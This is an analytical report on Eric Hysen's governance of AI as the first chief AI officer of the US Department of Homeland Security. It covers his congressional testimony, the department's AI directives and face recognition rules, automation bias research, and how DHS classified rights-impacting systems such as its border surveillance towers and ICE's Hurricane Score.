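# Eric Hysen on AI governance as the first chief AI officer of the US Department of Homeland Security

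## Hysen's post, the AI Task Force and his case for using AI

Eric Hysen is an American software engineer and government technology official who served as the first chief AI officer of the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) from September 2023 to January 2025. According to his official biography, *Eric Hysen*, he studied computer science at Harvard, worked at Google as an engineer and program manager, and became a founding member of the US Digital Service, a White House unit that recruits technologists into government. He then ran the department's own version, the DHS Digital Service. After working in California's state government and in nonprofits, he returned to DHS on February 1, 2021 as chief information officer, in charge of the department's computer systems, and he kept that job when he became chief AI officer. The business software company Salesforce hired him in August 2025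 as chief AI and transformation officer for legal and corporate affairs, according to CDO Magazine's *Salesforce Names Eric Hysen Chief AI and Transformation Officer* (2025). He still held that job in September 2026, when he appeared in Technology Magazine's *Top 10* (2026).

DHS is made up of agencies, which it calls components, under one secretary. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) inspects people and goods at the border. Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) enforces immigration law and investigates smuggling and child exploitation through its branch Homeland Security Investigations (HSI). The Transportation Security Administration (TSA) screens air passengers, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) handles disaster relief, and US Citizenship and Immigration Services (USCIS) decides applications for asylum, residence and citizenship. Another component defends civilian government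 networks. The department employs about 260,000 people, so a single AI rule from headquarters has to fit both a clerk who wants help with a memo and an agent who may arrest someone.

### The task force and the chief AI officer

The department had used AI for years before anyone held a post dedicated to it. In April 2023, a few months after the release of ChatGPT, Alejandro Mayorkas, then the secretary, set up the AI Task Force and put Hysen and Dimitri Kusnezov, the under secretary for science and technology, in charge. According to FEDagent's *DHS Launches Artificial Intelligence Task Force, New Efforts on China Security*, his memo gave the task force one year to operate and required a plan within 45 days and progress reports every 60 days. Its four priorities were fentanyl trafficking, supply chains, online child exploitation and critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.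 The task force was meant both to fight the harmful effects of AI, the role described in Government Executive's *The Homeland Security Department Announces Its First-Ever AI Task Force* (2023), and to expand DHS's own use of AI, which most of the priorities called for. Hysen later told Congress that it would oversee the department's trials of generative AI, which writes text or makes images.

Representative Nancy Mace, the South Carolina Republican who chaired the House subcommittee on government technology, objected to the task force. In a May 2023 letter from the House Oversight Committee (2023), her subcommittee complained that it would complicate an already fragmented federal approach. The subcommittee wanted the whole government to follow one approach, in line with the risk management framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal standards agency.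 Hysen answered that September that DHS was working to put the NIST framework into practice. Nextgov's *DHS must do more to appropriately govern AI, watchdog finds* (2025) reports that by early 2025 the department's inspector general had praised DHS for appointing a chief AI officer and setting up task forces, but had also listed 20 areas in which it still had work to do.

Mayorkas named Hysen chief AI officer on September 14, 2023. In the press release from DHS (2023), Hysen promised that new policies would keep the department's use of AI "free from discrimination". He had been more careful in June. HSToday reports that he told a Senate subcommittee then that the risk of unintended disparate impact (results that fall harder on one group) was real, and that the task force was still early in its work.

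At that point, there were few federal rules on agencies' own use of AI. Under an executive order that President Trump signed in December 2020, each agency had to publish an inventory of its AI use cases. DHS had listed 41 by the time Hysen was appointed, but the list was unreliable. Mace cited a Stanford white paper that reported DHS had left out an important facial recognition program. In February 2024 GAO, Congress's audit office, found that one of the inventory's two cybersecurity entries was not AI. It recommended that DHS verify what its components submit, and DHS agreed.

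President Biden went much further in an executive order of October 30, 2023. He required agencies to appoint chief AI officers, which DHS had already done, and gave DHS duties beyond its own software. According to Digital Government Hub's *U.S. Department of Homeland Security Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024), these duties covered AI in critical infrastructure and the danger that AI might help someone build weapons of mass destruction. In March 2024 the White House budget office, OMB, issued memo M-24-10, which set risk rules for agencies' own use of AI. Agencies had to meet minimum practices, such as real-world testing and human oversight, for systems whose output weighed heavily in decisions about people's rights or safety. Nextgov's *DHS launches new AI playbook for public sector* (2025) noted that January that Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order. He did so on his first day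 back in office.

A chief AI officer under M-24-10 decided which of the agency's systems fell under those rules and could exempt systems from them. Hysen also had powers from his older job as chief information officer, such as approving the components' uses of face recognition. But Mayorkas signed the department's principles on AI, and the components ran the systems.

### The case he took to Congress

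Hysen made his fullest argument for using AI on the afternoon of his appointment, before Mace's subcommittee. He made it almost entirely through examples.

His first example was San Ysidro, the border crossing between Tijuana and San Diego. More than 40,000 passenger vehicles pass through it each day, and an officer has less than a minute to assess each one, usually with no advance information about the people inside. In his written statement, *Testimony of Eric Hysen*, Hysen (2023) described a car flagged by one of CBP's machine learning models (software that learns patterns from past data). The model found a suspicious pattern in the car's crossing history in under 1.4 seconds. The officer considered the alert and sent the car to secondary inspection, where officers found over 75 kilograms of narcotics in the rear quarter panels and the gas tank. In his spoken testimony, Hysen said the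 drugs were nearly 60 kilograms of fentanyl and 16 of methamphetamine, according to the transcript, the House Oversight Committee's *How Are Federal Agencies Harnessing Artificial Intelligence?* (2024). He also wrote that referrals from such models had led to 240 seizures so far that year.

This is decent evidence that the models catch real smugglers and work fast enough for a border lane, but poor evidence of how well they work, because Hysen gave the number of seizures without the number of alerts. If, hypothetically, the models flagged one car in 1,000 at San Ysidro, that would be 40 cars a day, or a little over 10,000 between January and the hearing. Even if all 240 seizures had happened at that crossing, officers would have found nothing in about 98 of every 100 flagged cars. If the models had instead flagged one car in 20,000, nearly half the alerts would have been right. The figure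 of 240 is consistent with both rates. A low hit rate might still be worth accepting, since a fruitless search delays a driver while a missed load puts fentanyl on the street, but one would want to know the rate and whether the fruitless searches kept falling on the same sort of driver.

Hysen also did not compare the model's results with inspection without it. He wrote that in the past an officer would have had no reason to look harder at that car, but aloud he softened this to "would likely have had no reason". Officers also make their own referrals and might have caught some of the 240 loads without the model. A fair test would also search a random sample of cars and compare the results with those for cars the model flags and cars officers pick. No such test came up at the hearing. Two years later, CBP's measurement was still weak in a related program. GAO reported in September 2025 that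 the agency had not defined key performance measures for its new X-ray vehicle scanners. The scanners are separate from the crossing-history model, but Hysen had told the subcommittee that AI would do the first review of their images.

The second example was Operation Renewed Hope, an HSI campaign against online child sexual abuse that had ended the month before and identified 311 previously unknown victims. Agents used machine learning to enhance old images, which gave them new leads in cold cases. Hysen said the operation relied on the expertise of agents and their partners, and that AI was "an extra tool". The 311 is therefore a result for the whole operation, and he did not say how many of the victims the enhanced images helped to find. Enhancement software fills in detail by inference and can get a face wrong, but here an investigator checks the lead before anyone acts on it, and one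 correct lead can do great good. This is probably the most persuasive of his examples, even without a rate.

At airports the stakes are lower and travellers have a choice. Hysen had tried Touchless PreCheck in Detroit, where TSA and Delta Air Lines let passengers who opt in check a bag, clear security and board by having their photo taken. The system turns the live photo into a numerical template and compares it with templates of photos the passenger has already given the government, such as a passport photo. Anyone can ask for an officer to check their ID instead, whereas a driver at San Ysidro cannot opt out of a model that analyses crossing records. Hysen said testing had shown that the matching was free of demographic bias and verified identity better than the human eye, but he gave no error rates or figure for time saved. The program's benefits were still in question in early 2025, when,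 according to Biometric Update's *DHS struggles to implement AI strategy amid federal policy shifts*, the inspector general was auditing whether TSA's biometric screening improves security while protecting privacy.

Craig Martell, the Defense Department's chief digital and AI officer, testified beside Hysen and best stated what was missing. He defined modern AI as "statistics at scale" and concluded that every model will sometimes be wrong, so an agency has to plan for errors and put people around the system to correct them. Representative Clay Higgins of Louisiana, a former law enforcement officer, then asked Hysen whether AI might dull an officer's instincts. Hysen acknowledged the risk and replied that DHS used AI as "decision support" and that officers remained responsible for the decisions. He did not address Martell's point about error rates, and nobody on the subcommittee pressed him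 on it.

### How he understood the job

Hysen saw no need for a separate AI bureaucracy. He told the subcommittee that DHS sought to govern AI as an extension of how it already managed information technology, together with its privacy and civil rights officers, because the share of its systems that use AI would only grow. Six months later, at a security conference in Washington, he said, "You can't just create a head of AI in isolation," according to MeriTalk, and predicted that the share of software involving AI would approach 100 percent. He thought an agency should therefore strengthen its information office, data management and design work alongside any new AI post. He wanted the person in that post to know the agency's operations as well as the technology.

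The practical argument for this is that a chief information officer already has legal authority over technology spending and security, while a new AI chief without a budget or a veto could write principles that components ignore. The drawback is that ordinary IT management focuses on whether a system works, stays secure and comes in on budget. It does not naturally cover whether a model's mistakes fall on one group of travellers, or whether the department should have the system at all. Hysen relied on the privacy and civil rights officers for those questions, so a good deal depended on how much weight he gave their advice when his job was also to spread AI through the department.

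He also believed that agencies had come late to personal computers, the internet and the cloud and copied what industry had worked out, but that with AI, government was "right there with the private sector", learning at the same time. What DHS learned internally, he said, could set patterns for companies too. If he is right, DHS also has no settled practice to hold its suppliers to, because it is learning alongside them. Hysen said something close to this when DHS chose its suppliers for generative AI. In remarks to the New York Times that FEDagent's *DHS Announces AI Roadmap, Pilot Projects* repeats, he said "We cannot do this alone" and added that DHS needed the private sector's help in defining responsible use.

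### The roadmap and what came of it

On March 18, 2024, DHS published its AI roadmap for the year. It centred on three generative AI pilots, which the chief AI officer had picked from dozens of proposals, according to Security Today's *DHS Unveils Artificial Intelligence Roadmap* (2024). The pilots cost about $5 million and used large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. HSI tried them for searching and summarising investigative reports, and FEMA for drafting local governments' plans for reducing damage from disasters. At USCIS, trainee officers practised interviews with a model that played the refugee or asylum seeker.

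DHS reported in October 2024 that it had tested all three successfully. The findings, as Washington Technology's *DHS highlights hiring and project milestones on anniversary of Biden’s AI order* (2024) relays them, are modest:

| Component | What it tried | What DHS said it learned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| HSI | Summarising reports and finding key phrases across them | Open-source models gave it the flexibility to experiment and measure effectiveness |
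| FEMA | Drafting hazard mitigation plans | Users need to understand AI, and give feedback, before it enters an existing process |
| USCIS | Practice interviews for new officers | Officers liked the tool and found it easy to use |

None of this shows whether HSI solved more cases or whether USCIS trainees went on to interview people better. The FEMA lesson seems to be a polite way of saying that the users were not ready, and FedScoop's *DHS touts AI work and pilots a year after executive order* described that pilot as preliminary. The USCIS pilot came out best because language models' best-known fault, making things up, did no harm there and perhaps some good. Michael Boyce, who directed the department's AI experts, said he wanted the simulated applicants to be a little inaccurate, because real interviews go through interpreters and are full of confusion. At the 2023 hearing Hysen had also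 looked forward to AI that would help USCIS officers sort real applications by risk. The pilot did nothing like that, so its success is little evidence of how well such AI would work.

DHS (2025) released a playbook for other public bodies on January 7, 2025, in Hysen's last weeks in the post. It set out seven lessons from the pilots, one of which was to track each project against performance indicators. Hysen said he hoped the playbook would help other agencies use AI while "safeguarding the rights and privacy" of the people they serve.

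Meanwhile, he and Mayorkas had been hiring for the AI Corps, a planned group of 50 AI specialists that DHS announced in February 2024 and modelled on the US Digital Service, which Hysen had helped to found. The two men introduced the first ten in a DHS (2024) release that June. By the end of October the corps had 31 members, and it was due to reach 50 by the end of the year. Hysen also wanted to train existing staff. Edwards (2024), in *Eric Hysen on CIO Office’s Efforts to Advance AI Training*, reports his plan to build AI and data skills among more than 5,000 IT professionals and to offer every employee an AI literacy course covering bias and the false information that models can generate.

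For most headquarters employees, the most visible result of these efforts was DHSChat, an internal chatbot that the department launched on December 17, 2024. Hysen had told Congress in 2023 that DHS would try out generative AI to help staff research topics, understand department policy and draft routine documents, and DHSChat was meant for such work. The department opened it to roughly 19,000 headquarters employees and to pilot users in ten operating agencies, according to Boyce (2024) in *DHS's Responsible Use of Generative AI Tools*. Staff can give it non-public material because it runs inside the department's secure systems. HSToday reported in *DHS Launches DHSChat* that DHS had let staff use only public data with commercial chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

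## What DHS staff may not do with AI, and the role of human judgement

Between August 2023 and January 2025, DHS issued four main documents on how its staff could use AI. Hysen had a part in all of them but wrote only one in his own name.

| Document | Date | Who issued it | Hysen's part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Policy Statement 139-06, on AI in general | August 2023 | Mayorkas signed it | Co-chaired the task force that developed it |
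| Directive 026-11, on face recognition | September 2023 | The office of the under secretary for management, then under Randolph Alles in an acting role | Co-chaired the task force that developed it; approved each use as chief information officer |
| Memo on commercial generative AI | October 2023 | Hysen | Wrote and signed it |
| Directive 139-08, replacing 139-06 | January 2025 | Alles signed it | Sat on the working group set up to advise on a lasting AI policy |

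### The first prohibitions

Policy Statement 139-06 was mostly a set of principles, such as using AI only where it makes a mission more effective. It also contained three prohibitions, whose wording HSToday and Nextgov's *DHS creates new chief of AI and unveils safety policies* reproduce. DHS staff could not:

- base decisions that AI makes or supports on the "inappropriate consideration" of race, ethnicity, nationality, national origin, religion, gender, gender identity, sexual orientation, age, disability or medical condition, or collect, use or share data for AI on that basis;
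- use AI to improperly profile, target or discriminate against a person or entity because of those characteristics, in reprisal, or solely for exercising constitutional rights;
- use AI to enable "improper systemic, indiscriminate or large-scale monitoring, surveillance or tracking of individuals".

All three prohibitions depend on the word "improper" or a similar word. A qualifier was probably unavoidable, since an immigration agency cannot ignore nationality and a border agency monitors large numbers of people every day. But the policy prohibits very little until someone decides what is proper. None of the three prohibitions stopped an officer from acting on a model's output alone.

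Mayorkas meant 139-06 to be temporary. DHS had 12 months to produce a formal directive but took about 17. A working group of Hysen, Kusnezov and the heads of procurement, privacy, civil rights and policy was to advise Mayorkas on the directive.

### Face recognition

Directive 026-11 was much more specific. Under it, face recognition used to identify someone "may not be used as the sole basis" for a law enforcement or civil enforcement action. An investigator could treat a match as a lead but needed more than the match before taking enforcement action.

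The directive also required Hysen, as chief information officer, and the head of the component that wanted the technology to approve it for use. In an emergency, a component head could ask Hysen for a 30-day provisional approval, and had to notify the chief privacy officer, the civil rights office and the policy under secretary.

US citizens could opt out of face recognition for specific uses outside law enforcement, according to the DHS announcement. An airport ID check is one example. The opt-out did not cover criminal investigations or immigration arrests, where a false match could harm a person most.

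The directive also required tests for unintended bias, and DHS published results on January 17, 2025. HSToday's *Results of 2024 Report on DHS’s Use of Facial Recognition* notes that DHS tested the most significant uses at its Maryland Test Facility. Biometric Update's *DHS releases ‘comprehensive’ report on use of face biometric systems* describes the findings for eight priority uses. Fully operational systems, such as ID checks at airports and border crossings, worked more than 99 percent of the time on average.

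The exception was the prototype of Touchless PreCheck, the airport system that Hysen had cited to Congress in 2023 as thoroughly tested. Its face matching worked well, but a separate algorithm first has to confirm that the photo contains a face, and that step succeeded between 88 and 97 percent of the time, depending on skin tone and on self-reported race, gender and age. The system as a whole therefore treated some groups of passengers worse than others until testing exposed the fault, which is a good argument for the testing rule. TSA added a manual photo step that takes two or three seconds.

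Some CBP systems showed smaller gaps, of up to 2 or 3 percentage points, with a success rate of at least 97 percent for every group. DHS had designed this round of tests to reliably detect only gaps of 5 points or more, so it could not tell whether these smaller gaps were real. They may still matter, because a system with a 97 percent success rate for one group and 99 percent for another fails three times as often for the first, and CBP checks a great many faces.

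Hysen, who had by then left the department, said that DHS had adopted "the most stringent requirements of any federal agency" for face recognition, and added, "We're not perfect." The published figures support him best on ID checks, where the system compares a live photo of a traveller with one on file. They are much weaker evidence about investigations. HSI, for instance, searches for victims and suspects with Clearview AI, a commercial tool built on photos from social media. In investigations, DHS relied on human review and corroborating evidence.

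### The memo on chatbots

Hysen's October 2023 memo on commercial generative AI is the clearest record of his own view, and it was mainly permissive. He "determined that DHS must enable and encourage" staff to use such products responsibly, according to FedScoop's *DHS releases commercial generative AI guidance*. The department would keep a list of conditionally approved tools, which at first included ChatGPT, Bing Chat, Claude 2 and the image generator DALL-E 2. Staff could use them only with publicly available information. He suggested using them for first drafts "that a human would subsequently review", research on public sources and meeting preparation, and said he had found them valuable for such work himself.

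Hysen told FedScoop that DHS was issuing separate guidance for each type of AI because the technology was so broad. The two documents show why this makes sense. An employee loses only a few minutes to a bad first draft, while a bad face match may deprive someone of their liberty, so he could encourage drafting with AI and still require his own approval for face matching. But guidance written around particular products goes out of date quickly.

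In mid-2025 Hysen's successor, the new chief information officer Antoine McCord, dropped the earlier guidance, which he called outdated and too narrowly focused on commercial products (CDO Magazine, 2025). He told components to start restricting access to commercial tools and directed staff to internal ones. The ban also applied to the Coast Guard, where members could choose among three federal tools instead, according to *Coast Guard updates policy on using Generative AI tools* (Murray, 2025). The ban was easier to impose because headquarters staff already had a substitute in DHSChat, which the department had launched in Hysen's last weeks in the job.

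### AI as the sole basis and AI as one input

Alles signed Directive 139-08 on January 15, 2025, five days before the change of administration. FedScoop's *New DHS AI directive sets prohibited uses, expands acquisition governance* lists six prohibitions. DHS kept the bans on discriminatory decisions, profiling and mass surveillance from 139-06, and added emotional state and predictions of future behaviour to the list of characteristics. It also prohibited sharing its data or AI outputs with third parties for uses that break the law or government policy, and any other use of AI that breaks either.

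The remaining prohibition extended the face recognition rule to all AI. Staff could not use AI outputs as the sole basis for law enforcement or civil enforcement actions, or for denying government benefits. CDO Magazine lists arrests, searches, seizures, citations and fines as examples of enforcement actions.

AI as one input among others stayed legal. FEMA could use a model to pick out suspicious claims for disaster aid, but an employee would need a further reason to reject one. The difficulty is in how much that further reason has to weigh. Take the car at San Ysidro, which by Hysen's own account the officer would likely have had no reason to look at harder without the model's flag. Was the model the sole basis for the search? If the officer's own look at the flag counts as a second basis, then almost any use of AI with a person at the end of it passes. If it doesn't, one of Hysen's best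 examples might have broken the rule. (Border officers generally need no suspicion to search a car, so the search itself was lawful either way.)

If any human involvement is enough to satisfy a rule, the rule's effectiveness depends on the quality of that involvement. Representative Higgins had asked Hysen about roughly this problem in September 2023.

### Do officers still decide?

Higgins told the witnesses that he was strongly against using AI to enforce laws and regulations. According to the House Oversight Committee transcript, he compared AI with other tools that have replaced skills, citing engineers who cannot use a slide rule and drivers who rely on GPS and cannot read a map. He asked whether officers would lose their instincts in the same way.

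Hysen conceded the risk but called AI "decision support" for officers, who stayed responsible for the decisions. He added that officers would say repetitive paperwork dulls their focus on security, and that AI could take it over. Higgins said he had hoped for that answer.

It is not obvious why, because Hysen had answered a different question. Higgins had asked whether officers would get worse at judging, but Hysen's principle settles who is accountable for a bad arrest. An officer can be fully responsible for a decision and still have made it badly because of what a screen showed. The point about paperwork is fair, but it concerns different software from the models that flag cars.

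Psychologists call the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's advice automation bias, and there is good evidence for it. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave some participants in a simulated flight task a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. Those with the aid did worse at monitoring than those without it, missing events that it failed to flag. Some also followed its wrong advice even when instruments they knew to be accurate contradicted it.

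Experience seems to help, though not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) gave radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced rated about 80 percent of scans correctly when the suggestion was right and about 20 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced rated about 82 and 45 percent correctly.

*Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition* (Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin, 2020) reports an experiment closer to the department's work, in which 376 volunteers judged how similar pairs of faces were. When the volunteers saw an earlier verdict on a pair, their own ratings moved towards it. They could still tell faces apart as well as before, but they changed how much similarity they required for a match. It made no difference whether they thought the verdict came from a computer or a person. That helps Hysen a little,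 since it suggests that an officer who defers to a model might also defer to a colleague's tip. But the shift in ratings also means that a person who sees the verdict before comparing the faces is a weaker check than one who compares them first.

Emily Froude, a research analyst at the advocacy group Democracy Forward, has made this kind of objection about DHS directly. In *The Influence of AI on Human Decisions in DHS Surveillance*, Froude (2026) argues that the department escapes stricter rules by pointing to human review, and that people cannot review an AI output without being influenced by it. One of her reasons is that nobody can unsee an output. The same reasoning would count against informants' tips, which nobody can unsee either and which police work could not go on without. The research she cites for this reason, on how fake news affects memory, is also only loosely related to border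 enforcement.

Her other, better reason is that the system has already selected what to show and what to ignore by the time an officer sees an output. Her example is surveillance towers that scan the border and alert agents when they detect what is probably a person. An agent who drives out to an alert can see whether it was a person or a cow, and so can correct a false alarm. But nobody drives out to the places where the tower sent no alert, so a person it missed can go undetected. The errors of omission in the flight experiment were of the same kind, and making the agent responsible for the final decision does not prevent these errors.

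Hysen's reply holds up fairly well where an officer can check the output against independent evidence before much harm is done. At San Ysidro the search itself was the check, and a false flag caused a delay. His reply holds up badly where the officer has no other evidence. ICE's phone app Mobile Fortify scans people's faces in the street. Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *ICE launches new facial recognition app to identify people* reports that after the scan, the app directs the agent either to contact ICE to detain the person or to let them go. WIRED reported in February 2026 that ICE had used the app in the field 100,000 times, and that the app cannot verify who someone is. Representative Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House homeland security committee, said ICE officials had described a match as a "definitive determination" of a person's status, even over a birth certificate.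 An officer who treats a match that way disregards other evidence, so the app is no longer only supporting the officer's decision.

Martell, the Defense Department's AI chief, had offered a more practical answer at the same hearing. He wanted staff to train with a tool repeatedly until they knew when it was likely to fail, and to feed their corrections back into the system. Both this and careful review are expensive. In October 2026, an Agriculture Department IT official called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" after cuts (Will, 2026, *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*).

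### The rules after Hysen

Directive 026-11 would have been the natural check on Mobile Fortify, but DHS removed it from its website soon after February 14, 2025, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project's *DHS removes directive on face-recognition and face-capture technologies from website*. A DHS spokesperson said that such removals "do not represent a change in policy", and officials called the removal routine maintenance. Biometric Update's *Trump administration expands facial recognition while erasing oversight policy* contrasts this with a May 2025 staff report from the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, a federal watchdog, which noted that DHS had not clarified whether the directive still applied.

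WIRED's later reporting makes the official explanation hard to believe. Techdirt's *ICE, CBP Knew Facial Recognition App Couldn’t Do What DHS Says* quotes WIRED's report that, according to records, DHS approved the app in May 2025 after "quietly removing department-wide limits on facial recognition".

Critics have concentrated on consent. EPIC (2025), a privacy group that led a coalition letter against the app, objected that people cannot opt out and that ICE keeps the data for 15 years, even for citizens. Hysen's directive would not have let them opt out either, because its opt-out right covered only uses outside law enforcement. But the directive would have required bias testing, the chief information officer's approval, and some evidence besides the match before an agent detained anyone.

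DHS kept Directive 139-08, and a revised version took effect in September 2026. *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy* (Wilkinson, 2026) found it mostly in line with the original. DHS made minimal changes to the ban on improper large-scale surveillance and on improper predictions of emotional state or future behaviour. It removed or edited language on equity, underserved communities and environmental sustainability. The chief privacy officer previously had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, but now has to ensure only that it "complies" with them. DHS also has to share its custom code and models within the department and across government, and to publish AI code as open source.

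The most important addition lets the chief AI officer waive any requirement in the directive, including the prohibitions. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, objected that a waiver needs no independent review by the privacy or civil rights offices, no notice to Congress or the public, and no expiry date. "A rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule," he said. A waiver must be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy, but Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thought any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that met that condition.

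The condition protects some prohibitions better than others. No waiver can permit what the law already forbids, such as unconstitutional discrimination. The sole-basis rule is more open to waiver because it restricts conduct that would often be lawful without it. The same is true of the prohibition on surveillance that is lawful but that DHS had considered improper.

The department says publicly that the rules still apply. In September 2026 ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that could monitor a million people and identify potentially criminal behaviour before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told Wilkinson that the agency would assess any AI used under the contract for consistency with the revised directive. This does not answer the objection, because AI used under a waiver would also be consistent with the directive.

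Hysen's rules also had exceptions, though he issued no waivers of the White House's minimum practices for AI. In an emergency, 026-11 let him approve a new use of face recognition before the usual compliance work was complete. The approval was provisional and lasted 30 days, and the privacy and civil rights offices had to be notified.

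## Which AI systems count as affecting rights or safety

M-24-10 gave federal agencies until December 1, 2024 to bring any AI that affected people's rights or safety up to its minimum practices or stop using it. At DHS, Hysen decided which systems those were. He published the totals on December 16 in *AI at DHS* (Hysen, 2024) and explained some of his most disputed decisions.

### The test and the totals

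A system went through up to five steps:

1. Is it AI? M-24-10 left out automation "whose behavior is defined only by human-defined rules".
2. Does the use fall into a category that the memo presumed to affect rights or safety? Many law enforcement, travel and immigration uses did, so a large part of DHS's work started out under suspicion.
3. Is the output "a principal basis" for a decision or action with serious consequences? For rights, the decision had to concern a specific person or organisation and have a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect. For safety, the potential to significantly affect human life, the environment or critical infrastructure was enough.
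4. Does the system meet the minimum practices, such as real-world testing, human oversight and monitoring for discrimination?
5. If it does not, has OMB granted an extension, or has the chief AI officer waived the practice in question? Without either, the agency had to shut the system down.

According to DHS's *The Department of Homeland Security Simplified Artificial Intelligence Use Case Inventory* (2025), a system could fall into a category presumed to affect rights or safety without meeting either definition. The chief AI officer could then determine that the system did not affect rights or safety, and the minimum practices did not apply to it.

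The senior AI official in each component first decided, with lawyers and specialists, whether a system counted as affecting rights or safety. The privacy office, the civil rights office and the chief information officer's office then reviewed that decision, and Hysen made the final one. He was also chief information officer, so he ran one of the three reviewing offices.

Hysen counted 158 active use cases and classed 39 of them as affecting rights or safety. Ten of the 39 were not yet in use. Of the 29 that were, 24 met the minimum practices and five had extensions. He issued no waivers. He also determined that 27 systems did not affect rights or safety, although they fell into categories presumed to do so.

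Fourteen of the 24 compliant systems used face recognition or face capture, and DHS had already approved them under Directive 026-11. Hysen's office checked those approvals against the memo, and he thought the directive largely exceeded the memo's requirements. The other ten systems went through a new department-wide review.

The think tank New America saw the 27 exclusions as a retreat. Its *DHS Must Continue Publishing Its AI Inventory* (2025) says DHS first classified 33 percent of its AI uses as affecting rights or safety, then cut that share to 20 percent. The paper counts 198 entries, including inactive ones, so the percentages correspond to about 66 systems before the exclusions and 39 after. Even the lower share was above the 13 percent average at other agencies, as one would expect of a department that detains people.

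DHS's inventory listed only 67 use cases in 2023 and more than twice as many in 2024, but its actual use of AI may not have grown at the same rate. Some of the 67 were ideas that DHS never carried out or technologies that were not AI, and in 2024 the department merged near-identical entries. Those changes made the growth look smaller than it was. But Hysen's review also disclosed systems that DHS had previously kept off the list as sensitive. Nextgov's *Law enforcement is the leading DHS use case for AI* (2026) reports that the inspector general found the department had initially left out 66 uses, including ICE's face recognition system. Much of the increase may therefore have come from systems that DHS already used but had not disclosed.

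The inventory also became more reliable during 2024. Nextgov's *DHS inventory of AI systems for cybersecurity is ‘not accurate’* (2024) reports that GAO thought the mislabelled cybersecurity entry it found in February cast doubt on the whole list. DHS acknowledged that it did not confirm whether entries were really AI. In October, DHS issued new guidance that made a manager in each component responsible for accuracy, and an inventory lead at headquarters now reviews their submissions. GAO then marked its recommendation as implemented, according to its *Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

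### The towers and the meaning of "principal basis"

AI used to monitor a place for law enforcement was presumed to affect rights or safety. Hysen decided that the AI in CBP's surveillance towers, which distinguishes humans from objects of similar shape, did not, because agents review every image alert before deciding whether to act. He said he would have decided differently if the model predicted whether a person belonged to a smuggling group, or if its alerts sent agents out automatically. He still told CBP to meet the minimum practices by February 1, 2025, because of the public interest in the towers.

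Researchers at the Brennan Center objected to this ruling the following month. Just Security's *A Start for AI Transparency at DHS with Room to Grow* argues that the memo's test is whether the output is *a* principal basis, so it need only be an important factor, not the predominant one. Neither OMB nor DHS had publicly explained the phrase further. The article concludes that the towers plainly qualify, since their whole purpose is to start a series of events that ends with agents detaining people. Froude added in 2026 that CBP cannot watch the entire border itself, so the alerts determine where it sends armed agents.

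The critics seem to be right about the wording. An agent reviews the alert, but without it the agent might have had no reason to look at that piece of desert. The definition of rights-impacting AI requires a decision about "a specific individual". Hysen could have argued that sending agents towards an unidentified figure is not yet such a decision, but he did not give that reason.

His two conditions are sensible if read as a test of how far the agent has to trust the system's output without being able to check it. An agent can see whether a picture shows a person, but not whether that person works for smugglers. The test is a decent way to sort systems by risk, and it explains his ruling better than "principal basis" does. But M-24-10 did not set that test, and another chief AI officer would not have to apply it.

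Photo validation was much easier to classify. When someone applies online to USCIS for a work permit, a model checks whether the uploaded photo is good enough to print on the card. If it finds a problem, the applicant gets a warning and can ignore it or upload another photo. Although the model uses biometrics in an immigration service, it has no effect on whether USCIS grants the permit, so Hysen ruled that it does not affect rights or safety.

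This case counts against the Brennan Center researchers' broader conclusion that any use of AI in immigration is rights-impacting. They want basic safeguards on every system because they think an AI tool's risks are inseparable from those of the operation around it. Their argument is somewhat persuasive for a translation tool used in an enforcement interview, but much less so for a photo check that the applicant may ignore. The check could still give more false warnings to people with darker skin, which would be worth testing. The face detector in the Touchless PreCheck prototype may be a reason to suspect this. But reviewing the photo check as thoroughly as a tool that helps decide who is detained would take time from systems that need it more.

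### Hurricane Score

ICE's Hurricane Score estimates how likely a noncitizen released under electronic monitoring is to stop complying. It rates the person from one to five based on factors that include their number of violations, their time in the program and whether they have a travel document. A higher score means more intensive case management and possibly more intensive surveillance.

Hysen classed Hurricane Score as rights-impacting because it was one of many factors that inform officers' decisions. He was right to, but this is hard to reconcile with leaving out the towers. If being one of many factors is enough, a tower alert should also qualify. Human review doesn't justify the difference, because officers review the score too, and ICE trains them not to rely on it alone.

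Once he had classed it this way, ICE had to meet the minimum practices or shut the system down. The review found that ICE had not sufficiently tested the score for bias in the more than five years since it began using it in February 2019. Hysen's team and ICE compared the scores with who actually absconded and concluded that accuracy did not vary meaningfully by age, gender or country of origin. ICE agreed to keep testing, and Hysen declared the system compliant.

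This is the best evidence that the classification mattered. The test is harder to judge, because Hysen gave no figures. A score that predicted equally badly for everyone would also pass. ICE may also supervise people with high scores more closely, which could stop some of them from absconding and make correct predictions look wrong. The Brennan Center researchers credited Hysen with doing what a chief AI officer should, but pointed out that his post did not address other risks listed in the inventory. Those risks were that ICE might give high scores to people who were unlikely to abscond, or might have trained the model on unrepresentative data.

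Shah (2025), in *Five Findings from an Analysis of the US Department of Homeland Security's AI Inventory*, reports that DHS would not notify the individual or their attorney of the score. Paromita Shah directs Just Futures Law, a legal group that had campaigned for DHS to shut down such tools. She also objects that DHS kept approving systems after finding that they affected rights, but M-24-10 allowed this if the systems met the minimum practices. Her stronger objection is that DHS often certified its own compliance instead of using an outside reviewer, and that the civil rights office it relied on had no enforcement power.

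### The system that was not AI

The Risk Classification Assessment (RCA) affects a person's liberty more directly. After ICE arrests someone for an immigration violation, the RCA uses their community ties, criminal history and special vulnerabilities to assess whether they are dangerous or likely to flee. It produces a recommendation for certain detention decisions, but an officer makes the decision and a supervisor reviews it.

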